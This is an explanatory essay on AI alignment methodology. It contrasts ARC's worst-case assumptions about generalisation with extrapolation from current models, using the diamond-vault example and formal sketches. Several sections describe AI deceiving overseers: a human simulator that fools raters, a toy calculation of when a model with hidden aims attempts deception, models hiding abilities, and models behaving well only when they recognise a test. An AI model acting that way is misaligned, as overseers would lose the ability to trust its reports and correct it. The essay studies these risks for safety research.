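# Worst-case and extrapolative assumptions about generalisation in AI alignment research

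## Alignment, scaling and the unknown facts about generalisation

AI alignment research aims to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Researchers develop methods on current systems and hope to rely on them later for systems that may be far more capable than any person. Whether a method will work on those systems depends largely on generalisation, which is how a trained model behaves in response to inputs and situations its training did not cover. Nobody yet knows how the later systems will generalise. Some researchers, chiefly at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, assume the least favourable plausible answer and look for methods that would work even then. Most others extrapolate from the behaviour of current systems.

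### What "aligned" means

ARC's use of "alignment" goes back to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation in 2021. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples because they think the operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Researchers often call this narrow sense "intent alignment". On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the stereotypical bad case as a system that wants lots of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing. Teaching such a system more about the world would not help, and might well make things worse.

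Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They use "misalignment" only for cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They would call it a mistake if an AI running a power grid burned out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, but misalignment if an AI gave confident answers that it knew were wrong and that stood up to its overseers' scrutiny.

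In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. This is the failure he most wants to rule out. A chatbot that flatters its users may be misaligned, but it falls well short of egregious misalignment. People who use the term disagree widely about how likely such behaviour is. Christiano at first described it as an extreme and somewhat strange failure, but he reworded the passage after two readers objected, one of whom argued that optimising for almost anything produces it by default.

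Christiano's definition of alignment depends on the word "trying", and he admitted that it is unclear how to apply notions such as intention or motive to an AI system. He thought it a mistake to assume that a system tries to achieve whatever objective its developers trained it on. He gave humans as a counterexample, since evolution optimised them for reproductive fitness, yet they do not spend their lives trying to maximise it.

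### What training settles and what it leaves open

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers do not set these by hand. They feed the network an example, compare its output with the output they wanted, and express the gap as a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would lower the average loss fastest, and a program moves them a short step that way:

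θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss over the training examples, ∇L for its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and η for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step many times.

Many of the tasks people want AI systems to do have no reference answers to train on. Developers train models on these tasks by reward. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second network to predict the human scores and use its predictions as the reward, a method called reward modelling.

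The loss depends only on the model's outputs on the training cases, so two networks that produce the same outputs on all of those cases have the same loss, even if their internal computations differ. Other factors, such as the design of the network, the starting values of its parameters and the order of the examples, determine which of the two networks training produces, and nobody can yet predict the result from them.

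As long as the model is used on cases like those it was trained on, the difference may never matter. It starts to matter under distribution shift, when the model is used in situations unlike those in its training. Some shifts are mundane, such as a question on a subject that no training example covered. Alignment researchers worry most about the shift from work that people can check to work that they cannot.

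### Two models that agree in training

In the ARC report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built an example around this shift. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It operates locks, doors and other machinery in ways too complicated for the owners to follow, and it chooses its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The owners look at the predicted picture and approve the plans that look good. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false image, also looks good. So the owners also want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there.

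To train it to answer, they need cases with labels they can trust, so they use recordings in which a weaker AI runs the machinery and any attentive person can tell what happened. A few of these recordings include tampering, which is always clumsy and visible. Training could then produce either of two models. The report calls one the "direct translator", which puts the system's internal picture of the vault into human terms. The other is the "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the recording would conclude and gives that as its answer.

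| What happens in the vault | Diamond there? | Raters conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (in training) | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view (in training) | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens (in training) | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| The camera's signal changes in a way no rater can detect (after training) | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

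Let T(s) be the truth about a situation s, and H(s) what the raters conclude after watching the recording of it. The direct translator outputs T(s), insofar as the system's own picture of the vault is correct, and the human simulator outputs H(s). The owners picked training cases in which H(s) = T(s), so both models match every label and have identical loss, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Their answers differ exactly when H(s) and T(s) differ, which happens when someone or something has fooled the raters.

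Assuming perfect labels is optimistic. If the raters mislabel one training case in a thousand, the human simulator reproduces the error and matches all thousand labels, while the direct translator answers that case correctly and incurs a small loss. This difference pushes gradient descent towards the simulator.

Repairing this by adding the fourth row to the training data requires a correct label, and the row is defined as a case that the raters get wrong. The owners can stage some of these cases and label them correctly, since whoever did the tampering knows the answer. This helps with every trick a person could think of, but not with tricks that depend on knowledge no person has.

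If training produces the simulator, asking it questions doesn't help the owners. A plan that fools them on camera also gets the reassuring answer, so a search for plans that do well on both counts still favours tampering. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's overview of the organisation's work, describes the same difficulty more generally as the distinction between "make the world good" and "make the user think the world is good".

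None of this shows that training would produce the simulator. Christiano and his co-authors found it plausible at first glance that it would not, because the system has already worked out what is happening in the vault, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer. They claimed only that it is not obvious whether gradient descent would find the simulator or the translator.

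### A fact that nobody can look up

That makes it an empirical contingency, a fact about AI systems that could turn out either way and that only observation could settle. This dependence extends beyond the toy example of the vault. In *My research methodology*, Christiano observed that most possible techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how they change as developers scale them up.

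A method's most important property is scalability, meaning that it still works when developers apply it to much more capable systems. Even perfect performance today doesn't show that a method has this property. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda, put scalability first among its requirements and classed any solution without it as a stopgap. It proposed using reward modelling recursively, with each generation of trained agents helping people to evaluate the next. These agents would catch what unaided raters miss, but they would have to report their findings honestly, so the question about the vault applies to them too.

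The fourth row of the table cannot yet be tested directly, because it needs a system that can routinely deceive careful people about things that matter, and AI systems broadly more capable than their overseers do not exist yet. The problem may already be starting to appear, however. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, says that AI has arguably gone past the level at which reliable human supervision can deliver safety. Even so, a test on a present model measures only that model, and applying the result to a much stronger one requires further argument. Testers, like trainers, must also know the truth to mark an answer as honest or dishonest, so they can only set questions that they have some way of checking. They can imitate the real situation, for instance by using raters who know less than the experimenters do, but then they must argue that the imitation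 is close enough.

Some of the possible answers would also make the measurement unreliable. A model that behaved well only because it believed it was being tested would pass the test. The March 2026 post reports no very significant scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing cooperative) in current models. It adds that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they are already quite aware of their situation.

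Christiano and colleagues feared that a strategy good enough for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, and that clear warning might come too late to devise another. Shah and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which developers must research and prepare defences against severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them.

### What a usable method may cost

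An easy way to protect the diamond in the vault problem is to refuse every plan that the owners do not fully understand, but this fails against any thief whom only an incomprehensible plan would stop. If systems that run such plans work better, somebody will also have a strong incentive to build them. Alignment researchers therefore ask that a method be competitive, meaning that it adds so little expense and reduces performance so little that developers would not drop it for an unsafe alternative. ARC's report allows only slightly more computation than it takes to train an "unaligned benchmark", a comparable system built without the safeguard.

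*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance (how well the system does the relevant tasks compared with its rivals), cost, and date (whether the safe system is ready as soon as the others). A method can be competitive in one of these respects but not another. Competitiveness also depends on unknown facts, though some of them look easier to measure. Christiano gave the example of a theoretical argument that might establish that an aligned system costs only a bounded factor more, in which case it would matter a great deal whether the factor was 1.01 or 101.

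### The choice

Whether an algorithm is scalable may depend on unsettled empirical questions, including how advanced AI will generalise. In October 2024 Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, wrote that in such cases ARC tries to make "worst-case assumptions instead of attempting to extrapolate from today's systems". A worst-case assumption gives the unknown fact its least favourable plausible value. In the vault example, the researcher supposes that training produces the human simulator and looks for a method that still works. With an extrapolative assumption, the researcher expects the unknown fact to follow the pattern in present systems. This means finding out which of the two models training tends to produce now, checking whether the tendency holds as models grow, and planning on the assumption that it will continue.

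The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the main proponent of the first stance. It says it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if its researchers can see any plausible story about how the algorithm eventually breaks down. ARC also runs experiments, though Hilton said these serve mostly to suggest and probe theoretical ideas.

The second stance is the common one, especially at the large AI companies, and Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set it out with unusual care. They rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. From this they conclude that they can keep testing their approach as capabilities improve, and that it need only be robust to systems that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, rather than to arbitrarily capable ones.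 *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* makes a similar but looser argument that developers are still able to improve alignment and that there is "reason to hope this trend will persist".

Researchers who assume the worst case don't necessarily expect it. In 2026, Christiano, who leads ARC, estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

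## What it means to assume the worst about generalisation

Researchers who assume the worst about generalisation judge every proposed alignment method as pass or fail. In *My research methodology*, Christiano rules out a method as soon as he can tell one plausible "failure story", even an unlikely one, in which the method produces an egregiously misaligned AI or is not competitive.

### A formal version

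Christiano states the test in words. What follows is a reconstruction of it in logical notation, not his own formula. Let W be the set of hypotheses about generalisation that are consistent with what researchers know. Each hypothesis w in W specifies which model a given training procedure would produce and how that model would behave in every situation, including those its training did not cover. Write C(m, w) for "method m is competitive if w is true" and E(m, w) for "method m produces egregious misalignment if w is true". Then

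m passes if and only if, for every w in W, C(m, w) is true and E(m, w) is false.

This can be pictured as a game against an adversary who sees the method before picking w, so which hypothesis is worst depends on the method. If the owners of the diamond train their system on labelled recordings, the adversary picks a hypothesis under which training produces the human simulator. If they refuse every plan they can't follow, the adversary picks one under which larger models find far better plans than people can follow, so refusing those plans gives up too much.

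The definition doesn't use probabilities. If the owners think training on labelled recordings has, say, an 80% chance of producing the direct translator, and so of working, the method still fails the test. Probability matters only when a researcher decides whether a hypothesis is credible enough to include in W.

The definition also gives a limit on what a pass is worth. A method that passes can fail only if the true hypothesis lies outside W, so

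P(m fails) ≤ P(the true hypothesis is not in W).

If the researchers drew W too narrowly, the method may fail however carefully they checked it.

The test requires one method that works under every hypothesis. Finding a different method for each hypothesis is easier, but that only helps someone who can tell which hypothesis is true. "Test the model, then choose a safeguard" is itself a method, and it passes only if its test of the model gives the right answer under every w in W, including any in which the model behaves well because it has detected the test. A method can still rely on measurement. Christiano said he would be thrilled to have a scheme that depended on a few clearly defined quantities that experiments could measure.

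### What the adversary may not change

The adversary can't change the training procedure, so the harmful model in a failure story has to be one that training could plausibly select. In the comments under his post, Christiano said he checks this by describing a model that does well on the training cases and does harm elsewhere, then trying to refute the story by finding another model that would do even better in training or that gradient descent would reach more easily. This check rules out a model that answers at random, but not the human simulator, which matches every label.

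Christiano also assumes that the model is competent, so his worst case is a very capable model with the wrong aims. He dismisses any story in which things go wrong because the model is too weak, and he sees no need to align models that can't use language or roughly understand what people want. But he allows the model to think in an unrealistically simple way, for instance by deriving everything it does from a list of axioms. Many readers objected that real neural networks look nothing like this. He replied that he knew of no alignment scheme that relied on the model's thinking being complicated, and doubted a method could handle complicated thinking if it couldn't handle simple thinking.

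Finally, researchers can declare an assumption about the world and discard any story of failure that violates it. Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which says roughly that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence, people with aligned AI of similar strength could do too. Declaring an assumption makes the test easier to pass, but everyone can see the assumption and argue about it.

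The adversary chooses everything else, including what the network computes internally, how it behaves outside its training cases, how both change as developers build larger models, and how soon those models arrive.

### Why W has to leave things out

If W contained every conceivable hypothesis, no method could pass, as a small example from ordinary prediction shows.

Twelve numbered points are each labelled A or B. A learner sees the first ten labels, which alternate A, B, A, B and so on, and must predict the last two. Of the 2¹² = 4,096 ways to label twelve points, only 2² = 4 fit the ten known labels. The table gives the number of errors for each possible pair of predictions under each of these four labellings.

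| True labels of points 11 and 12 | Predict A, B | Predict A, A | Predict B, B | Predict B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B, B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every column contains a 2, so every predictor gets both points wrong under one of the labellings. Every column also averages 1 error, the same as a coin toss. Nothing in the ten labels favours continuing the alternating pattern, though most people would continue it. The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning generalise this result. Averaged over all possible labellings, no learner does better than any other on the points it has not seen.

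If the researcher now assumes that at most one of the two remaining points breaks the pattern, the bottom row is removed. Predicting A, B then gives at most one error, while each of the other three predictions can still give two. With this smaller W, the researcher can use the worst case to tell good predictors from bad ones, which was not possible with the larger W.

The example doesn't show that worst-case alignment is impossible. Avoiding egregious misalignment is a more modest goal than being right about every unseen case, since a model can be wrong about both points without deceiving anyone. A predictor that can answer "don't know" can avoid being wrong under all four labellings, but it isn't much use if it gives that answer too often, so the test also requires competitiveness. It is an open question whether an AI system can be safe under every plausible hypothesis and still be useful.

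In practice, the stance is worst-case about one aspect of the world and fairly trusting about the rest. In an overview of the Alignment Research Center's work, one of its researchers says never to assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour. For example, low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to assume that the average loss is low. Part of the danger is that random tests can miss failures. A model that fails on 3% of inputs has about a one in twenty chance of passing all 100 tests, and a model that fails once in a million inputs will almost certainly pass them all.

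Yet the same researcher is content to learn about the inputs by sampling. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so the researcher has to measure it. The model is treated differently because gradient descent has optimised its parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the inputs that way. This assumption seems reasonable for homework questions but is less safe where users are trying to trick the model.

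### When a failure story counts as plausible

Christiano decides what belongs in W by asking whether a story is plausible. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on technical safety, asked him how compelling a failure story had to be before he would give up on an algorithm. Christiano set a low bar, answering in the comments on *My research methodology* that a story is basically plausible until someone proves it implausible.

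He has used this bar to reject the simplest method, training an AI to make plans that people approve of. In his failure story, the AI learns to fake what its overseers see. He thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and possibly a long way off. But he saw nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to look for another method.

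A story fails if it contradicts itself, a known fact or a declared assumption. Researchers look for contradictions by adding detail. Christiano dropped one of his own stories when he noticed that it required a computer to simulate, at a low physical level, a world containing that same computer. He soon found a version without this flaw. He doesn't count strangeness against a story, because he says fully concrete stories about future technology are hard to write and tend to sound odd as they get more detailed.

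Shah wasn't sure that this standard could exclude anything. He offered a template that seems to fit every method. In it, developers train a model without considering some circumstance, the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in that one, and then that circumstance arises. Nothing anyone knows contradicts this. If it counts as a failure story, every method fails the test, and the test is as useless as it was with all four labellings in the table.

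Christiano replied that he often starts from something like this template, then asks what about the rule and the circumstance leads the AI to kill people. He keeps making the story more specific to see whether it stays plausible. He can't do this indefinitely, because a complete story would have to specify billions of parameters, so if he finds no problem after a limited number of attempts, he accepts the story as plausible. Both men agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah said he could not yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions about it.

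Two careful researchers can apply the same test to the same method and disagree because they include different hypotheses in W, which is a weakness in the definition. Christiano admits that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise". He points out that modern cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only later developed exact definitions.

The formula requires a method to work under every hypothesis in W, but researchers can only check the stories that somebody has thought of. When a reader of the post raised this point, Christiano answered that it would matter little until someone had an algorithm with no known failure story, which he thought was a long way off. At that stage he would look for an argument that no such story can exist. A single good failure story is enough to reject a method, but if researchers haven't found one, they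 may just not have looked hard enough.

### Five levels of caution

Another comment on the post, probably by Daniel Kokotajlo, placed Christiano's standard on a five-step scale. Each step describes what it would take to convince a researcher that a method is good enough.

| Step | The researcher is satisfied when | Who the commenter thought would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how the method works | Many AI labs |
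| Typical-case | After a hard search for ways it could fail, failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome | Labs with large, respected safety teams |
| Worst-case | After a hard search, no plausible failure comes to mind | Christiano |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, no logically and physically possible failure comes to mind | Nobody named |
| Security mindset | As for ordinary paranoia, and there is also an explicit argument for safety from concrete, highly likely premises | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit |

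The commenter also asked Christiano what counts as plausible. His approach would be close to ordinary paranoia under a loose standard and close to typical-case alignment under a strict one.

Christiano answered that he didn't see worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different. Plausibility is a spectrum, and he saw no need to draw a firm line on it. As the work goes on, the most plausible remaining failure should become steadily less plausible, until it is obviously not going to happen. He regarded the security mindset as a more distant stopping point for the same kind of research, and he expected experiments to increasingly replace theory as researchers moved towards it.

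His answer works if the line moves because researchers have found arguments against the remaining stories, but not if they start admitting every possible story. Taken literally, ordinary paranoia has the same problem as the twelve points, since nothing in logic or physics forbids a neural network that behaves well on every training case and badly on all others. A learned system can pass only if researchers limit the test to plausible stories.

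### Pessimism, hostile inputs and the security mindset

Christiano's own forecasts have been fairly moderate, though people often mistake the worst-case stance for a gloomy forecast. On AXRP in 2021 he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20% worse in expectation. He also told a more pessimistic critic that much of their disagreement came from how likely they thought "winging it" was to work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation, which he considered far more likely than the critic did. He was also hopeful about the research, putting the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50%. If the search failed, he guessed, it would probably turn up simple cases in which misalignment seems unavoidable.

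The worst-case stance also differs from robustness to worst-case inputs. Engineers who test for this robustness search for an input that makes one finished model misbehave. If f is the model and X the set of possible inputs, they want f(x) to be acceptable for every x in X. In the worst-case stance, the model itself is unknown, because each hypothesis w yields a different model. Even if engineers find no bad input for today's model, they learn little about which model next year's training will produce.

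In the vault, a direct translator might give a wrong answer when it sees some bizarre pattern of pixels, which would make it fragile but not deceptive. A human simulator might never make mistakes because of odd pixels and still report that the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so. The two problems overlap when a model behaves well on almost everything but misbehaves when it receives one particular signal. A method that passes the worst-case test must also handle that model if it belongs in W.

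Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has urged alignment researchers to adopt the security mindset, a term from computer security. According to a reader's summary of his views in the discussion of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he holds that keeping a system secure takes some deeper skill than ordinary paranoia. On the five-step scale, the extra requirement is a positive argument for safety. Christiano's test requires only that nobody can find a plausible failure, so a method could pass it before anyone could explain why it is safe.

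One commenter with a security perspective described the security mindset as getting the probabilities right when an intelligent opponent may be at work, rather than as assuming the worst. A coincidence that would almost never happen by accident becomes likely if somebody is trying to bring it about. On this view, the defender still weighs probabilities, whereas the worst-case test does not use them once W is settled.

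### Shlegeris's list of reasons

Researchers assume the worst for several reasons, some of which justify more pessimistic assumptions than others. In 2021 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, listed six of these reasons and argued that people often confuse them. He thought researchers should respond quite differently to the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched, depending on why they are assuming the worst.

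One reason to assume the worst is that something may be optimising against the researchers. Suppose an unaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden traps. The AI will probably find a trap that they miss. Even if only one possible action in a million is disastrous, that doesn't make the proposals safe, because the AI isn't choosing at random. Calling a trap far-fetched is a weak objection, since an opponent will use it if it works.

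This differs from a situation in which most of the available options are bad. Some researchers argue that training can reach a deceptive model in more ways than it can reach an aligned one. That would make a bad result likely even though gradient descent does not specifically select for deception. If half of the models it might find were aligned, Shlegeris says, there would be a 50% chance of getting one. Evidence about the proportion of bad models is therefore a proper answer to the worry. He thought alignment researchers often confused the two arguments, and had noticed himself making a related mistake the day before he wrote the list.

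Many unlikely failures can also add up. Shlegeris doubted that a terrorist would infiltrate the team labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but he guessed that there were about a hundred equally plausible scenarios. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of happening (an illustrative figure, not his), the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A researcher who discards all hundred when choosing W, because each seems too unlikely, may therefore discard a substantial risk. Shlegeris also credits a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, with the more general point that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, so leaning towards bad outcomes corrects a known bias.

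A different reason concerns where effort does the most good. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve,

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the amount of alignment progress and d is the difficulty of the problem. The benefit of a little more progress is the slope of this curve, P(1 − P). It is 0.25 when P is 50%, but only about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same work is worth about 25 times as much in the middle. Researchers who think success is likely should therefore concentrate on worlds that are worse than they expect. Those who think failure is likely should concentrate on worlds that are better than they expect, which is the opposite of assuming the worst. The calculation also ignores how many other people are already working on each kind of world.

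The remaining reason is generality, and it fits Christiano's test best. A cryptographer designs a private channel on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message, while knowing that most messages have no eavesdropper. A channel that stays private under this assumption will also stay private under any milder one. If no such channel exists, the cryptographer has learned that people must protect their messages in some other way. Likewise, Christiano wants a method that avoids egregious misalignment however the empirical facts turn out. He would drop a failure story if someone showed that it contradicts a known fact, or if he declared an assumption that rules it out, but not merely because it is improbable.

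## What it means to argue from present systems

Researchers who make extrapolative assumptions expect the pattern in present AI systems to continue in future ones, just as most people would expect the alternating labels A, B, A, B to continue. Unlike the worst-case test, this approach uses probabilities. If a method has an 80% chance of producing the direct translator, these researchers try to improve it rather than rule it out.

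### Trends, small analogues and step-by-step arguments

The simplest way to extrapolate is to fit a trend across models of different sizes. Suppose developers train three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power, and the models answer dishonestly in 8%, 4% and 2% of tests. (These figures are invented.) The rate halves with each tenfold increase in computing power C, so the developers fit the curve

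f(C) = 8% × 2^(−log₁₀ C)

and extend it to larger models. But a second curve fits the measurements about as well. It adds another cause of dishonesty, which contributes only 0.01 percentage points in the largest model tested but grows fiftyfold with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Computing power | Halving trend | Halving trend plus the growing cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tested) | 8% | 8.00% |
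| 10 (tested) | 4% | 4.00% |
| 100 (tested) | 2% | 2.01% |
| 1,000 (not tested) | 1% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 (not tested) | 0.5% | 25.5% |

The developers would need nearly eight million test questions to distinguish 2% from 2.01%. They choose the simpler curve because they have seen no evidence of a further cause. A researcher using the worst-case test would ask only whether the further cause is plausible.

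Some of the failures that worry researchers don't occur yet, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Researchers can instead build a small analogue of the future problem. For example, they have trained strong models on labels from weaker ones to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They can also train a small model to deceive and test which safeguards remove the deception, but deception that arises by itself in a large model may respond differently.

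In the step-by-step argument, developers align a model that they can still check, and it helps them align a slightly more capable successor, which then helps with the next. At each step, their methods only have to work on the next generation, so the argument doesn't rely on one long extrapolation.

### The case for experiments

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company works mainly by experiment. It argues that science and engineering rarely advance quickly without close contact with the object of study. There are too many possible AI systems, failures and safety techniques to explore by thought alone, and people who try may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

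Researchers have made both mistakes about neural networks. Many long assumed on theoretical grounds that training might get stuck in local minima, parameter settings that no small change improves even though much better settings exist elsewhere. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network misjudges them, came as a surprise.

Christiano also valued experiments in *My research methodology* because he saw a reasonable chance that they would uncover "unknown unknowns" that change how researchers think about alignment, or facts that make the problem easier. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only empirical work would matter.

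Experimenters also produce methods that developers can use now. Anthropic gives the example of Constitutional AI, which reduces the need for human feedback by having a model judge outputs against written principles. Working on such methods gives teams practice in applying them to real systems. But some methods work only on large models, and a company that studies the largest models may speed up the development of dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledges this risk but considers the research necessary.

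### Four premises

An argument from present systems can be set out as four premises:

1. A regularity holds in the models that researchers have tested.
2. Whatever produces the regularity persists as models become more capable.
3. The tests register the regularity itself, and not the models' reaction to being tested.
4. If the regularity fails, it fails visibly and while there is still time to correct it.

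The first three premises support a prediction about the next models. The fourth protects developers if the prediction is wrong. Measurements can establish the first premise, but the other three need further support, and relying on them is the main weakness of the extrapolative stance. A method that passes the worst-case test doesn't need those three premises, as long as the set of hypotheses W includes the true one.

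Even the first premise can be hard to establish. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, reports in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that, on several measures, models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. Someone who doubts this can examine those measures or propose others. Barak adds that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes that come with greater capability, so the trend could be real and continue, yet still not be enough.

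### Which findings survive a change of scale

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, has argued both for and against the second premise. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) takes its theme from "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson's essay about how changes in quantity produce changes in kind. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed densely starts a nuclear reaction.

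Machine learning has had similar surprises. Nobody specifically trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models to translate text. When they did so after seeing only a few examples, their score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 5 to 25 between the versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters.

Other researchers found a sudden change, which they called "grokking", during the training of a single model. After 1,000 training steps, the network could solve all its training problems but almost no new ones. Its score on new problems began to rise after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by one million. Its performance on the training problems alone would have given little warning of this improvement.

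Steinhardt concluded that pure trend extrapolation undermines itself. He dated four large shifts in AI to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. These shifts came closer and closer together, so extrapolating from them means expecting trends to break more and more often. He admitted in an appendix that extrapolating from four cases was "pretty sketchy", so he also looked at other sciences and found such shifts common there, especially in biology.

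Yet he also thinks well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to the same series of posts, describes this as his biggest disagreement with researchers who rely mainly on philosophical argument. One case he gives is adversarial examples, which researchers discovered in 2013 and which have persisted through large changes in how developers build and train networks. Training on such examples has remained the main partial remedy.

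Another of his cases is data efficiency. From about 2016, researchers found that a network first trained on a lot of general data needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more general data reduced the number further. If that trend continued far enough, a network with enough general training should learn a task from very few examples, as GPT-3 did. The sudden jump in translation scores would have looked like a break to researchers tracking those scores, but it continued the older trend in data efficiency. So the second premise depends partly on choosing the right trend to extend.

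Steinhardt also pointed to the biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Some of their colleagues doubted that such simple organisms could reveal much about complex ones, but many of the findings carried over to humans. He accepted that the common ancestry of all life makes this less surprising, but he thought this reason was much clearer in hindsight than at the time. One reader objected that these biologists already knew a good deal about humans, whereas aliens who had only seen bacteria might predict that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two.

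Steinhardt was fairly optimistic about generalisation itself. He imagined a scale for how networks behave when their training has not settled what they should do, from 0 for completely random behaviour to 10 for exactly what the developers intended. He put current networks at about 8 if their training data was diverse and they performed well on it. He expected a network to generalise in one of a few natural ways, so developers would need little further information to steer it to the right one.

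Choosing one of k equally likely possibilities takes log₂ k bits of information. The vault example has two candidates, so one bit would be enough to choose the direct translator. But the owners' training cases supply none, because both candidates give the same answers on all of them. Steinhardt accepted that developers may be unable to get the missing information by checking a model's outputs, and hoped to get it from better interpretability tools, which researchers use to study the computations inside a network.

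### What models can do and what they will choose to do

An alignment method may require models to have a particular ability, such as modelling some aspects of human preferences. Christiano called the claim that models have such an ability unusually easy to test. In *My research methodology*, he wrote that if 2021 models can do a task, later models probably can too. Developers rarely want to lose an ability that people find useful, and more capable models can usually do more. One clear success is also enough to show that a model has the ability.

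A model's failure at a task is poor evidence that its successors will fail too. If developers consider a model safe only because it can't do something dangerous, they may need another reason to consider the next model safe. A model might also fail on purpose to hide an ability, whereas it is much harder to fake a success.

Claims about models' propensities (what they will choose to do) are harder to extrapolate. Researchers need only one example to show that a model can deceive its overseers, but to show that it never will, they have to cover every situation it might meet, including those that arise only once it is more capable. A model that could not get away with deception has little reason to try, so it may be honest partly because it is not yet capable enough to deceive successfully.

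A toy calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose that a model has aims its developers don't want and that it would gain G if it deceived them successfully. It would lose L if they caught it, and its chance of success is p. If it simply compares expected gains and losses, it attempts deception when

pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

If L is three times G, the threshold is 75%. If the chance of successful deception rose from 10% to 90% over nine generations of such models, in steps of 10 percentage points, the first seven generations would behave perfectly and the eighth, with an 80% chance, would attempt deception. The models' ability would rise by the same amount each time and their aims would never change, but their behaviour would change all at once. Researchers who had observed only the first seven generations would have found no trend towards deception.

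Some propensities, such as a habit of flattering users, don't require the model to calculate anything and could change gradually. The danger of a sudden change is greatest in models that pursue hidden aims and weigh their chances of success, which are also the models that alignment researchers fear most.

This distinction also limits what we can conclude from the hopeful claim in Anthropic's statement that larger models should have a more accurate picture of human values and find them easier to learn. The claim is mainly about ability. A human simulator also needs an accurate picture of people, because it uses that picture to predict what they will believe. In the vault example, a more capable system is probably better able to put what it knows into human terms, but that doesn't mean it will do so when asked.

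### When a model recognises the test

The third premise fails if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Frontier models already recognise some tests. How much this matters depends on how many badly motivated models a test would still catch.

Suppose that 10% of models like the one under test have hidden aims, and that every model without hidden aims passes. If the test catches one in five of the models with hidden aims, then after a pass the probability that this model has them is

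0.08 / (0.08 + 0.90) ≈ 8%.

If every model with hidden aims recognises the test and behaves well, the probability stays at 10% even after a thousand repetitions, because every model passes every time.

Anthropic describes a range of scenarios, from optimistic ones in which existing techniques are nearly enough to pessimistic ones in which alignment is essentially impossible. It warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If Anthropic's models passed even very hard tests, they could therefore be either very safe or very dangerous. Anthropic thought telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

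Anthropic concluded from this that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it is not. This default resembles the worst-case stance, but Anthropic would let evidence overturn it, which would need to come from tests that satisfy the third premise.

### Whether failures give warning

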